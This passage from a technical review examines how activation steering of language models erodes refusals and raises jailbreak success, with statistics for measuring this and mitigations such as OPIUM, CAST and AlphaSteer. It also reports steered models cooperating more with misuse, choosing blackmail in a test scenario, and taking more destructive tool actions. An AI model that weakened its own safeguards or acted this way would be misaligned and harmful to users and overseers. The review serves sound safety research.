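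They also matched the controls differently. Vectors of the same length can disrupt a model's output by very different amounts, so Luo and colleagues scaled every vector until it changed the model's predictions on neutral prompts by a KL divergence of about 0.1. This tests whether another vector that disrupts the model equally would have the same effect, whereas matching by length tests whether another vector of the same length would. The table shows their results for Qwen3-14B, where the real vector had an effect of 4.23.

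| Control vectors | Effect that 5% of controls exceed | Controls that beat the real vector | Typical cosine with the real vector, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.01 |
| Random mixtures of the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.34 |
| The same pairs of prompts, with random signs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.58 |

Purely random directions are the easiest controls to beat, because they are nearly perpendicular to the real vector. The last kind is much harder to beat. To make it, Luo and colleagues randomly flip the sign of each pair's difference before averaging. This should cancel the concept and keep the other properties of the data, but it often leaves much of the concept in place. Suppose each difference has a component of 3 along a shared direction and 4 in directions that vary from pair to pair. With random signs, averaging shrinks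 both parts at about the same rate, so the result still has a typical cosine of about 0.5 with the original, however many pairs there are. The four controls that beat the real vector had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it. Because these controls were so similar to the real vector, their better results are only weak evidence against it. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the cosines along with the p-value.

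An orthogonal perturbation (steering with v + u, where u is perpendicular to v) tests whether the results depend on the details of one vector. If many perturbed vectors still produce JSON but their attack success rates range from 3% to 20%, the model can be steered to produce JSON without the higher rates. The researcher should report the length of u, since a short u gives a near copy of v. If u is as long as v, the sum is about 41% longer than v and disturbs the model more. Scaling the sum back to v's length avoids the extra length but reduces the v component to 71% of its original length.

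The last control is an unsteered model prompted to answer in JSON. It shows whether the harm comes from the JSON format itself or only from steering. If only steering causes it, the developer could use the prompt instead. The comparison is fair only if both methods produce valid JSON about equally often.

### The judge can change the answer

Xiong and colleagues measured refusals of harmful requests from SorryBench with two automatic judges. One is a small classifier that detects text that reads like a refusal. The other is a 7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to classify whether an answer complies with a request. The table shows how compliance steering changed the refusal rate measured by each judge.

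| Model | Small classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 85% → 79% | 90% → 83% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 25% → 11% | 86% → 30% |
| Gemma-7B-it | 85% → 53% | 90% → 68% |

The judges' figures are close for unsteered Llama-2 and Gemma but differ by 61 points for unsteered Llama-3. The higher figure seems more plausible, because unsteered Llama-3 gave harmful answers to only 2% of HarmBench requests. However, that test used different requests and didn't count refusals.

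Steering lowered Llama-3's refusal rate by 14 percentage points according to one judge and by 56 according to the other. But by either count, more than half of its refusals disappeared (56% for one judge and 65% for the other). If a paper reported only the drop in percentage points, changing the judge could make the same vector look four times as harmful.

A judge can even make steering appear to change the refusal rate when it doesn't. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests both with and without steering towards JSON output, but the steered refusals come inside a JSON object. A judge that recognises 95% of refusals in prose and 75% of refusals in JSON would report a fall in the refusal rate from 76% to 60%. Checking the judge only on unsteered answers wouldn't reveal the error.

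People should label a random sample of answers from both the steered and the unsteered model, including some that an automatic judge marked safe. When Luo and colleagues compared their automatic judge with three human raters, it scored 0.56 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, and they decided not to base any formal conclusions on it.

### How many requests are enough?

When Xiong and colleagues attacked Llama-2 with PAIR, 5 of 50 requests succeeded without steering and 10 of 50 with the compliance vector. If the two sets of results were independent, the usual test statistic would be

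z = (0.20 − 0.10) / √(0.15 × 0.85 × (1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 1.4

where 0.15 is the success rate in both sets combined. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about 16% of the time.

But the same requests appear in both sets, so the test should be paired. McNemar's test uses only the requests whose outcome changed. If all five original successes recurred with steering, five requests changed from failure to success and none changed the other way, which gives a p of about 0.06. If none recurred, ten changed from failure to success and five from success to failure, and p is about 0.30. The PAIR result therefore can't reach the usual 5% level, however many of the original successes recurred.

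For TAP, which went from 10 successes to 17, the same calculation gives a value anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.25. The totals don't show which value is right, so researchers should publish the result for each request.

Small increases need far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 5% at the 5% level, a study with independent samples needs about

n = 7.85 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.03² ≈ 590

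requests with steering and as many without. (The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and power.) HarmBench has 400, and a study of that size would miss such a rise about a third of the time. A paired test can do better. If steering unlocked new requests and never lost any, about 260 shared requests would be enough.

Answers to the same harmful request are likely to be related, even when the request is put into different jailbreak texts, so another version of a request adds less information than a new request would. Goyal and Daumé's 2,500 prompts, for example, contain only 100 different harmful requests. The analysis should treat each request, with all its versions, as one unit.

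Even if a model gives no harmful answers to n independent requests, its true rate of harmful answers could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. That is 0.75% for 400 requests and 6% for 50.

### Showing that two vectors are interchangeable

A small Cohen's d between the outputs of two vectors doesn't prove that the vectors are equivalent, because a noisy experiment can produce a small d by chance. Suppose researchers compare 100 outputs from each vector and find d = 0.12, close to the averages that Venkatesh and Kurapath report. The standard error is about √(2/100) = 0.14, so the 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.35. The data are compatible with no difference, but also with a difference well above Venkatesh and Kurapath's limit of 0.2.

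An equivalence test starts by assuming that two vectors' effects differ by enough to matter, and looks for evidence that they don't. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then tests whether the true difference is below the upper margin and above the lower one. At the 5% level, the vectors pass if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margins. With 100 outputs per vector and margins of ±0.2, no result could pass, because the interval extends 0.23 either side of the estimate even when d is zero. If the two vectors were equivalent, about 430 outputs per vector would give an 80% chance of showing it.

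Researchers have to set the equivalence margin before they run the test, because otherwise they can move it to fit the results. In a test with 50 random perturbations, Venkatesh and Kurapath found average effect sizes (d) between 0.24 and 0.29 for three of ten combinations of model and trait. These averages exceed the pair's own margin, but they describe the effects as "well within the small-effect range" and still count the test as evidence of equivalence.

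It also helps to set the margin as a fraction of the original vector's effect. If v barely changes the trait, even an unsteered model could pass as equivalent to one steered with v. Suppose v raises a politeness score from 0.40 to 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The researcher could first confirm that effect, then require the other vector's average score to be within 0.04 of v's, which is a tenth of the effect. That would take about 240 outputs per vector.

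If the two vectors passed, they would be trait-equivalent for politeness. A developer who wants to swap one for the other also needs to know that they do the same harm, which takes much more testing to show. If both have an attack success rate of 5%, showing that their rates differ by less than 2 percentage points would take about 2,000 requests for each vector.

A developer who only wants to know whether her vector is safe enough can run a one-sided version of the test. If steering leaves a 2% attack success rate unchanged, she needs about 600 requests with steering and 600 without to show that it adds less than 2 percentage points. Finding "no significant increase" with 50 requests is much weaker evidence that the vector is safe.

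### Benchmarks of side effects

*SteeringSafety*, a benchmark from ICML 2026, covers more kinds of side effect. It has 18 datasets in nine areas, including refusal, bias, hallucination, reasoning, social behaviour such as sycophancy, and moral and political judgement. The researchers steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with five methods, aiming to remove refusal, reduce hallucination or reduce bias.

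Let s be a dataset's score without steering and s′ its score with steering. The benchmark defines

effectiveness = average of (s′ − s) / (1 − s) over the target datasets

entanglement = √(average of (s′ − s)² over the other datasets)

If steering raises a target score from 0.6 to 0.8, it closes half the gap to a perfect score, so its effectiveness is 0.5. Entanglement measures the typical size of the side effects, which can be much smaller than the worst one. If the score on one of 16 other datasets falls by 30 points and the rest stay the same, entanglement is only 7.5 points. Because the changes are squared, improvements also raise entanglement as much as declines of the same size. Developers should therefore check the score on each dataset too.

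Average entanglement on reasoning stayed below 2% in every case, while social behaviour and moral and political judgement changed by more than 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. An exam like MMLU could miss most of these changes. Steering against hallucination also shifted models' political views, by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. In one version of the experiment, it left Llama-3.1-8B more biased and partly jailbroken, although reducing hallucination is a harmless aim.

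By default, the researchers rejected any combination of layer and strength that shifted the model's predictions on harmless instructions by a KL divergence above 0.1. Without this filter, steering to reduce refusal or hallucination became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. A developer can run the same check, which takes little compute, before the more demanding tests.

The other steps are still needed alongside the benchmark. Its two measures compare a steered model only with the unsteered one, so they can't separate the effect of a particular direction from the effect of disturbing the model in general. Its refusal test also uses plain harmful requests, and Goyal and Daumé found that testing with these can miss most of the damage.

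### Steering in developers' own safety tests

Controls also matter when developers use steering to test a model. In the test of Claude Opus 4.6 that thezvi discusses, suppressing the model's awareness of being tested made it cooperate somewhat more with misuse but had limited effects on other evaluations. Anthropic offers two explanations, both involving that awareness. A third possibility is that the steering itself may have disturbed the model, which developers can test by steering with random or unrelated vectors.

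A replication on GLM-5, an open model, suggests that this possibility is serious. gentic.news reports that vectors with unrelated meanings, such as one about where to place things on shelves, changed how often the model chose blackmail in a test scenario as much as vectors about evaluations did. If this secondhand report is right, the result seems to favor using unrelated vectors as controls, although the article argues that they can't serve as a neutral baseline. These controls showed that the change in blackmail couldn't be attributed to evaluation awareness, which a comparison with the unsteered model alone would have missed.

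*Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that steering with vectors for peaceful or relaxed emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Vectors for frustration, paranoia or perfectionism had the opposite effect. The disturbance caused by steering wouldn't easily explain these opposite effects on its own. The researchers also found the same pattern without steering, as the model's activations showed more positive emotion just before destructive actions.

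That last check is useful because it doesn't require pushing the model into an unusual state. The result also means that a developer who wanted only a calmer tone could make a model more reckless with its tools, and a test containing only harmful requests would not detect the change.

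## Can a vector keep its wanted effect without the side effect?

Observationally equivalent vectors give the same outputs on every prompt, including harmful requests and jailbreaks, so swapping one for another does not change the jailbreak risk. Trait-equivalent vectors only have to score alike on the tested trait. For example, two vectors could produce equally good JSON even though only one of them weakens refusals.

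Doing well on a test of the wanted behaviour therefore doesn't show that a vector is safe. But if many vectors produce JSON equally well, the developer may be able to find one that does less harm.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a model has two numbers per token. Let a = (1, 0) be the trait direction, so that a·v is the amount by which a steering vector v raises the trait score, and let w = (0.6, 0.8) be the refusal direction. (This example is an illustration that doesn't come from any paper, and real models aren't this simple.) For v = (1, −1),

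a·v = 1 and w·v = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2

so steering produces the trait but weakens refusal. For v′ = (1, −0.75),

a·v′ = 1 and w·v′ = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0

so the trait score is the same and refusal doesn't change.

The angle θ between a and w determines whether a developer can find such a vector. The shortest vector that raises the trait by 1 without changing refusal has length 1/sin θ. In this example, that length is 1.25, shorter than v. If a and w were 6 degrees apart, the length would be about 9.6, and a vector that long would probably disrupt the model in other ways. If they were parallel, no such vector would exist. With w = (−1, 0), for instance, any vector that raises the trait by 1 lowers refusal by 1.

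Compliance steering is close to the parallel case, because complying more means refusing less. JSON output has no such obvious connection with refusal, so there may be more room to choose a vector that avoids the side effect.

The example also assumes that w is the same for every prompt. In a real model, a vector's effect depends on the prompt. Under a jailbreak, w might be (0.28, 0.96). Then w·v′ = 0.28 − 0.72 = −0.44, so v′ weakens refusal, though less than v does. A vector chosen because it doesn't weaken refusal on plain requests may therefore still weaken it under jailbreaks.

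### Searching for a safer vector

Developers may already have several vectors to choose from. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria et al., 2026) compared a vector made to reduce sycophancy with three ready-made vectors for playing a skeptic, a judge and a devil's advocate. The role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the sycophancy vector, with absolute cosines below 0.17. On average, they still reduced sycophancy 68% as much as that vector did in Gemma 2 27B and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B.

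The Qwen result is less impressive because random vectors of the same length also reduced sycophancy in that model. The role vectors beat the average random vector by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations in Qwen, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 in Gemma. Kelkar and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks, so a developer who preferred the skeptic vector would have to measure its attack success rate.

Aravindan and colleagues search directly for a safer vector with the same effect. Their method, OPIUM, starts from an existing vector v₀ and adjusts it to make this quantity small:

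L(v) = |z(x, v) − z(x, v₀)|² + λ|z(y, v) − z(y, 0)|²

Here x is a harmless prompt, y is a harmful one, and z is the residual stream at the last token, a few layers after the steering point. The first term keeps the model close to its original steered state on harmless prompts. The second, weighted by λ, keeps it close to its unsteered state on harmful ones. The new vector must have the same length as v₀, so the method can't succeed just by weakening the steering.

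The search takes minutes on one graphics processor and uses 32 harmless and 32 harmful prompts. The original corrigibility vector raised the attack success rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 28.7% to 45% on plain requests. The table shows the rates with the new vectors for each layer at which OPIUM compares the activations.

| Layer compared | Attack success rate | Trait score |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 28.4% | 68.7% |
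| 24 | 26.6% | 68.7% |
| 26 | 32.2% | 69.0% |
| Last | 34.1% | 70.7% |

All four vectors are much safer than the original. Aravindan and colleagues report that OPIUM kept the trait while bringing attack success below the unsteered rate in every evaluation. But in these tests and three others with different values of λ, five of the seven Qwen vectors still had attack success above the unsteered rate. The other two were below it by a margin that could be due to chance, since the standard error with 320 requests is about 2.5 points. These two also had slightly lower trait scores than the vectors that compared activations at the last layer, so there may still be a small trade-off.

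With the new vector, Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate fell well below the unsteered model's, in one case from 25.6% to 16.9%. The formula isn't designed to produce this drop, because its second term rewards behaving like the unsteered model. The new vector may be adding refusal as well as removing the harm. Aravindan and colleagues measured the wanted effect with multiple-choice questions about the trait, which wouldn't show whether Llama also refused harmless requests more often.

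A simpler alternative to OPIUM removes the vector's component along a refusal direction and then restores the vector's length. This didn't fully restore safety in Qwen and weakened the trait in Llama. OPIUM's search found better vectors, which supports the idea that there is room to choose among vectors with the wanted effect. However, the test covered only two models and two traits, and it used only plain requests, so it doesn't show whether the safer vectors remain safe under jailbreaks.

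Using the unsteered model as the standard also has a drawback. Aravindan and colleagues give the example of a vector that makes a model answer in another language. The ideal refusal would be in that language, but OPIUM would pull the model back towards refusing in English. Similarly, a model steered to write JSON could end up refusing in ordinary prose, which a program that expects JSON couldn't read.

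### When the two effects are almost the same

Aravindan and colleagues also tried to repair a vector that increases refusal of both harmful requests (the wanted effect) and harmless ones (the side effect). In Qwen, the vector lowered the attack success rate from 32.5% to 14.1%, but it also lowered the share of harmless requests that the model fully answered, from 56.3% to 38.4%.

OPIUM repaired the side effect, raising that share to 61.3%, but the attack success rate went back up to 27.5%, which undid nearly three quarters of the safety gain. In Llama, it recovered less than half of the lost answers and undid half of the safety gain.

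Choosing another refusal direction may not help much. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared several directions at different steering strengths. For every direction, stronger steering increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. Directions related to safety and content policy took effect at lower strengths than those related to a model's lack of ability or to unclear requests, but the trade-off was similar. The directions still differed somewhat at moderate strengths, so a developer who needs only a small increase in refusal has more reason to compare them.

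### Putting harmful requests among the examples

A developer who wants fewer needless refusals can include harmful requests in the data used to make the vector. Xiong and colleagues tried this with 50 harmless instructions, each followed by a helpful answer, and 50 harmful prompts, each followed by a refusal. They called the resulting vector STEER-BIND and tested it only on Llama-3-8B.

| | Unsteered | Compliance vector | Mixed-data vector |
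|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| Attack success rate, plain requests | 4% | 36% | 5% |
| Attack success rate, CoP | 73% | 93% | 76% |

On these figures, mixing the data removed almost all of the harm. The mixed-data vector raised the attack success rate by 1 point on plain requests and 3 points under CoP, while the compliance vector raised it by 32 and 20 points.

But the mixed-data vector may have had almost no effect, since all three of its figures are close to the unsteered model's. The test of the wanted behaviour can't rule this out. Llama-3 refused only 2% of harmless requests without steering, so if the test used 100 requests, as the paper's main test did, the drop to 1% is a single request. Gemma-7B-it would have been a better choice, because it refused far more harmless requests and the compliance vector stopped nearly all of those refusals. If a mixed-data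 vector did the same without changing the attack success rate, it would clearly have kept the benefit without the harm.

Goyal and Daumé tested the same idea more thoroughly. They made vectors with and without refusals of harmful requests among the examples of good behaviour, and used them to stop four models from refusing harmless requests that look harmful. Besides difference in means, they tried these methods:

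- A linear probe uses the weights of a classifier that separates good examples from bad ones.
- A supervised vector comes from an optimisation that makes the wanted answers more likely.
- ReFT-r1 combines those two ideas.
- Partial orthogonalisation computes a direction for needless refusals, subtracts part of the direction for proper refusals, and removes what is left from the model's activations.

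The table gives the average change over the four models, in percentage points, calculated from their results. The first three columns of figures are for vectors made with the harmful requests, and the last is for vectors made without them. Partial orthogonalisation always uses harmful requests, so it has no figure in the last column.

| Method | Harmless requests answered | Safety, plain requests | Safety, jailbreak texts | Safety, jailbreak texts, no harmful examples |
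|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | +17.0 | −2.5 | −18.8 | −17.5 |
| Linear probe | +15.0 | −4.3 | −16.0 | −17.5 |
| Supervised vector | +9.5 | +1.8 | −12.3 | −22.5 |
| ReFT-r1 | +14.5 | −2.3 | −16.8 | −17.3 |
| Partial orthogonalisation | +13.3 | +1.8 | −14.0 | n/a |

All five methods mostly kept ordinary refusals, and all five lost much of their safety under jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B lost the most, between 19 and 30 points. (Goyal and Daumé describe this as a drop of 35% to 55%, which is the loss as a share of the unsteered score.)

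For three of the four methods tested both with and without harmful examples, adding the examples made almost no difference under jailbreaks. They helped only with the supervised vector, where they cut the loss from 22.5 points to 12.3 but also cut the benefit from 16.3 points to 9.5. Both fell to a little over half their original size, so the vector may just have had a weaker effect overall.

Methods that led models to answer more harmless requests also usually reduced safety more. On average, safety under jailbreaks fell by a little over one point for each point gained on harmless requests, roughly what we would expect if the two effects were nearly parallel. But the pattern is looser in individual models. Llama-3.2-3B gained the most from steering and often lost the least safety.

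The vectors made without harmful examples also did little damage on plain requests, so the harmful examples don't seem to be what protected ordinary refusals in this experiment. The choice of strength and the number of layers steered are more likely reasons. Goyal and Daumé steered at one layer, while Xiong and colleagues added their compliance vector at nine.

A similar problem appeared when Goyal and Daumé steered models to rely on a supplied text over what they had learned in training. The models still answered well without a text, but their accuracy fell by 10 to 25 points when the text was on a related topic yet irrelevant to the question. It is hard to make a model rely on useful text without also making it rely on misleading text, much as it is hard to make it answer harmless requests without also making it answer harmful ones that look harmless.

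Developers could add jailbreaks to the examples or use them to choose the steering strength. Goyal and Daumé warn that this may not protect against new kinds of attack.

### Steering only some requests

A fixed vector is added to every request. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, instead make the model's own activations decide whether steering takes place. Their method, known as CAST, uses a second vector c, called the condition vector. In its simplest form,

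h′ = h + αv if |cos(h, c)| > t, and h′ = h otherwise

where t is a threshold. (In some layers the inequality goes the other way.) If c = (1, 0) and t = 0.5, an activation of (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6 and receives the vector. An activation of (1, 4) has a cosine of 0.24 and doesn't.

Lee and colleagues use CAST to add refusal, with rules such as "refuse if the request is about hate speech". For the general rule to refuse harmful requests, they computed c from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories and the same number of harmless instructions. In one example, an ordinary refusal vector made a small Qwen model refuse to name two countries that use the euro. With CAST, the model answered, although it listed the European Union as a country.

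A developer could reverse the rule and turn off her JSON vector whenever a request looks harmful. On those requests the model would be exactly the unsteered model, with the same risk. Suppose the attack success rate is 2% without steering and 20% with it, and the condition recognises 90% of harmful requests. If the requests it misses are typical, the overall rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

But attackers look for requests that a model doesn't recognise as harmful. Goyal and Daumé plotted the activations of Qwen2.5-7B along their two main directions of variation and found that harmful requests with jailbreak texts lay close to harmless ones. A condition that relies on those two directions would miss many of the jailbreaks and leave the JSON vector on. Other directions might separate the requests better, so the developer would also need to test the condition under jailbreaks.

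CAST takes little compute to run. The implementation in *C-ΔΘ* (2026) checks the condition only while the model reads the prompt, so it can't respond if an answer becomes harmful later. Setting up CAST takes more work, because the developer has to search for the right layer and threshold, but Lee and colleagues say most of their experiments take under an hour to reproduce.

The bigger problem is that the condition can classify harmless requests as harmful. *AlphaSteer* (2025), which proposes a competing method, found that models with CAST scored 0% on two sets of maths problems. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the maths problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused to solve them. The condition may have learned to separate harmful prompts from everyday instructions, and maths problems don't resemble either.

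*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports the opposite problem with using CAST to make models less toxic. The condition often failed to turn steering on, especially in Gemma 2 2B, so increasing the strength did little. Models mostly kept their general abilities, but a small Qwen model got worse at MMLU and at predicting text. The paper recommends varying the strength with the input instead of switching steering fully on or off.

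### A vector that vanishes on harmless requests

AlphaSteer also aims to add refusal only where it's needed, but without a threshold. It replaces the fixed steering vector with a matrix M that computes a new vector from each activation:

h′ = h + αMh

The method chooses M so that Mh is close to zero for harmless requests and close to a refusal vector for harmful ones.

Suppose harmless requests have activations h such as (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0), a harmful request has (2, 1, 4), and the refusal vector is (0, 1, 0). If M multiplies the third coordinate by 0.25, puts the result in the second, and sets the others to zero, then Mh is (0, 0, 0) for both harmless requests and (0, 1, 0), the refusal vector, for the harmful one. Adding Mh to h therefore leaves the harmless activations unchanged at any steering strength.

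AlphaSteer uses the null space of harmless activations, which consists of directions absent from those activations. This is different from the Jacobian's null space. A direction in the Jacobian's null space has no first-order effect on the output, so adding it changes almost nothing, whereas the later layers may respond strongly to the directions AlphaSteer uses. AlphaSteer's null space is more closely related to the covariance that Venkatesh and Kurapath measured, which describes how activations vary across prompts. A large null space of this kind would help AlphaSteer but wouldn't make steering vectors interchangeable.

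With enough varied harmless prompts, real activations will probably vary at least slightly in every direction, in which case only M = 0 would leave them all exactly unchanged. To use any other M, a developer has to ignore directions in which harmless activations vary very little. Ignoring more directions gives her more freedom to add refusal, but it also raises the risk of changing activations on unusual harmless requests, such as maths problems if her examples contain none.

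*AlphaSteer* reports better resistance to jailbreaks without a loss of general ability. That resistance depends on jailbroken requests keeping some feature that harmless requests lack. If a jailbreak changed the harmful activation in the example to (2, 1, 1), the method would add only a quarter of the refusal vector. If the jailbreak changed the activation to (2, 1, 0), the method would add nothing. Goyal and Daumé's plot suggests that jailbreaks shift activations in this way, but it shows only the two main directions of variation, not the minor ones that AlphaSteer uses.

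Adding a JSON vector can make AlphaSteer change the activations of harmless requests. If the developer adds the JSON vector v first, AlphaSteer receives h + v and adds αM(h + v). Even if Mh is zero for every harmless request, Mv may not be, and then every harmless request gets the same unwanted addition, αMv. With v = (0, 0, 2) in the example, that addition would be half of the refusal vector. To avoid this, the developer would have to compute M from harmless activations that already include the JSON vector, and recompute it each time she changed the vector or its strength.
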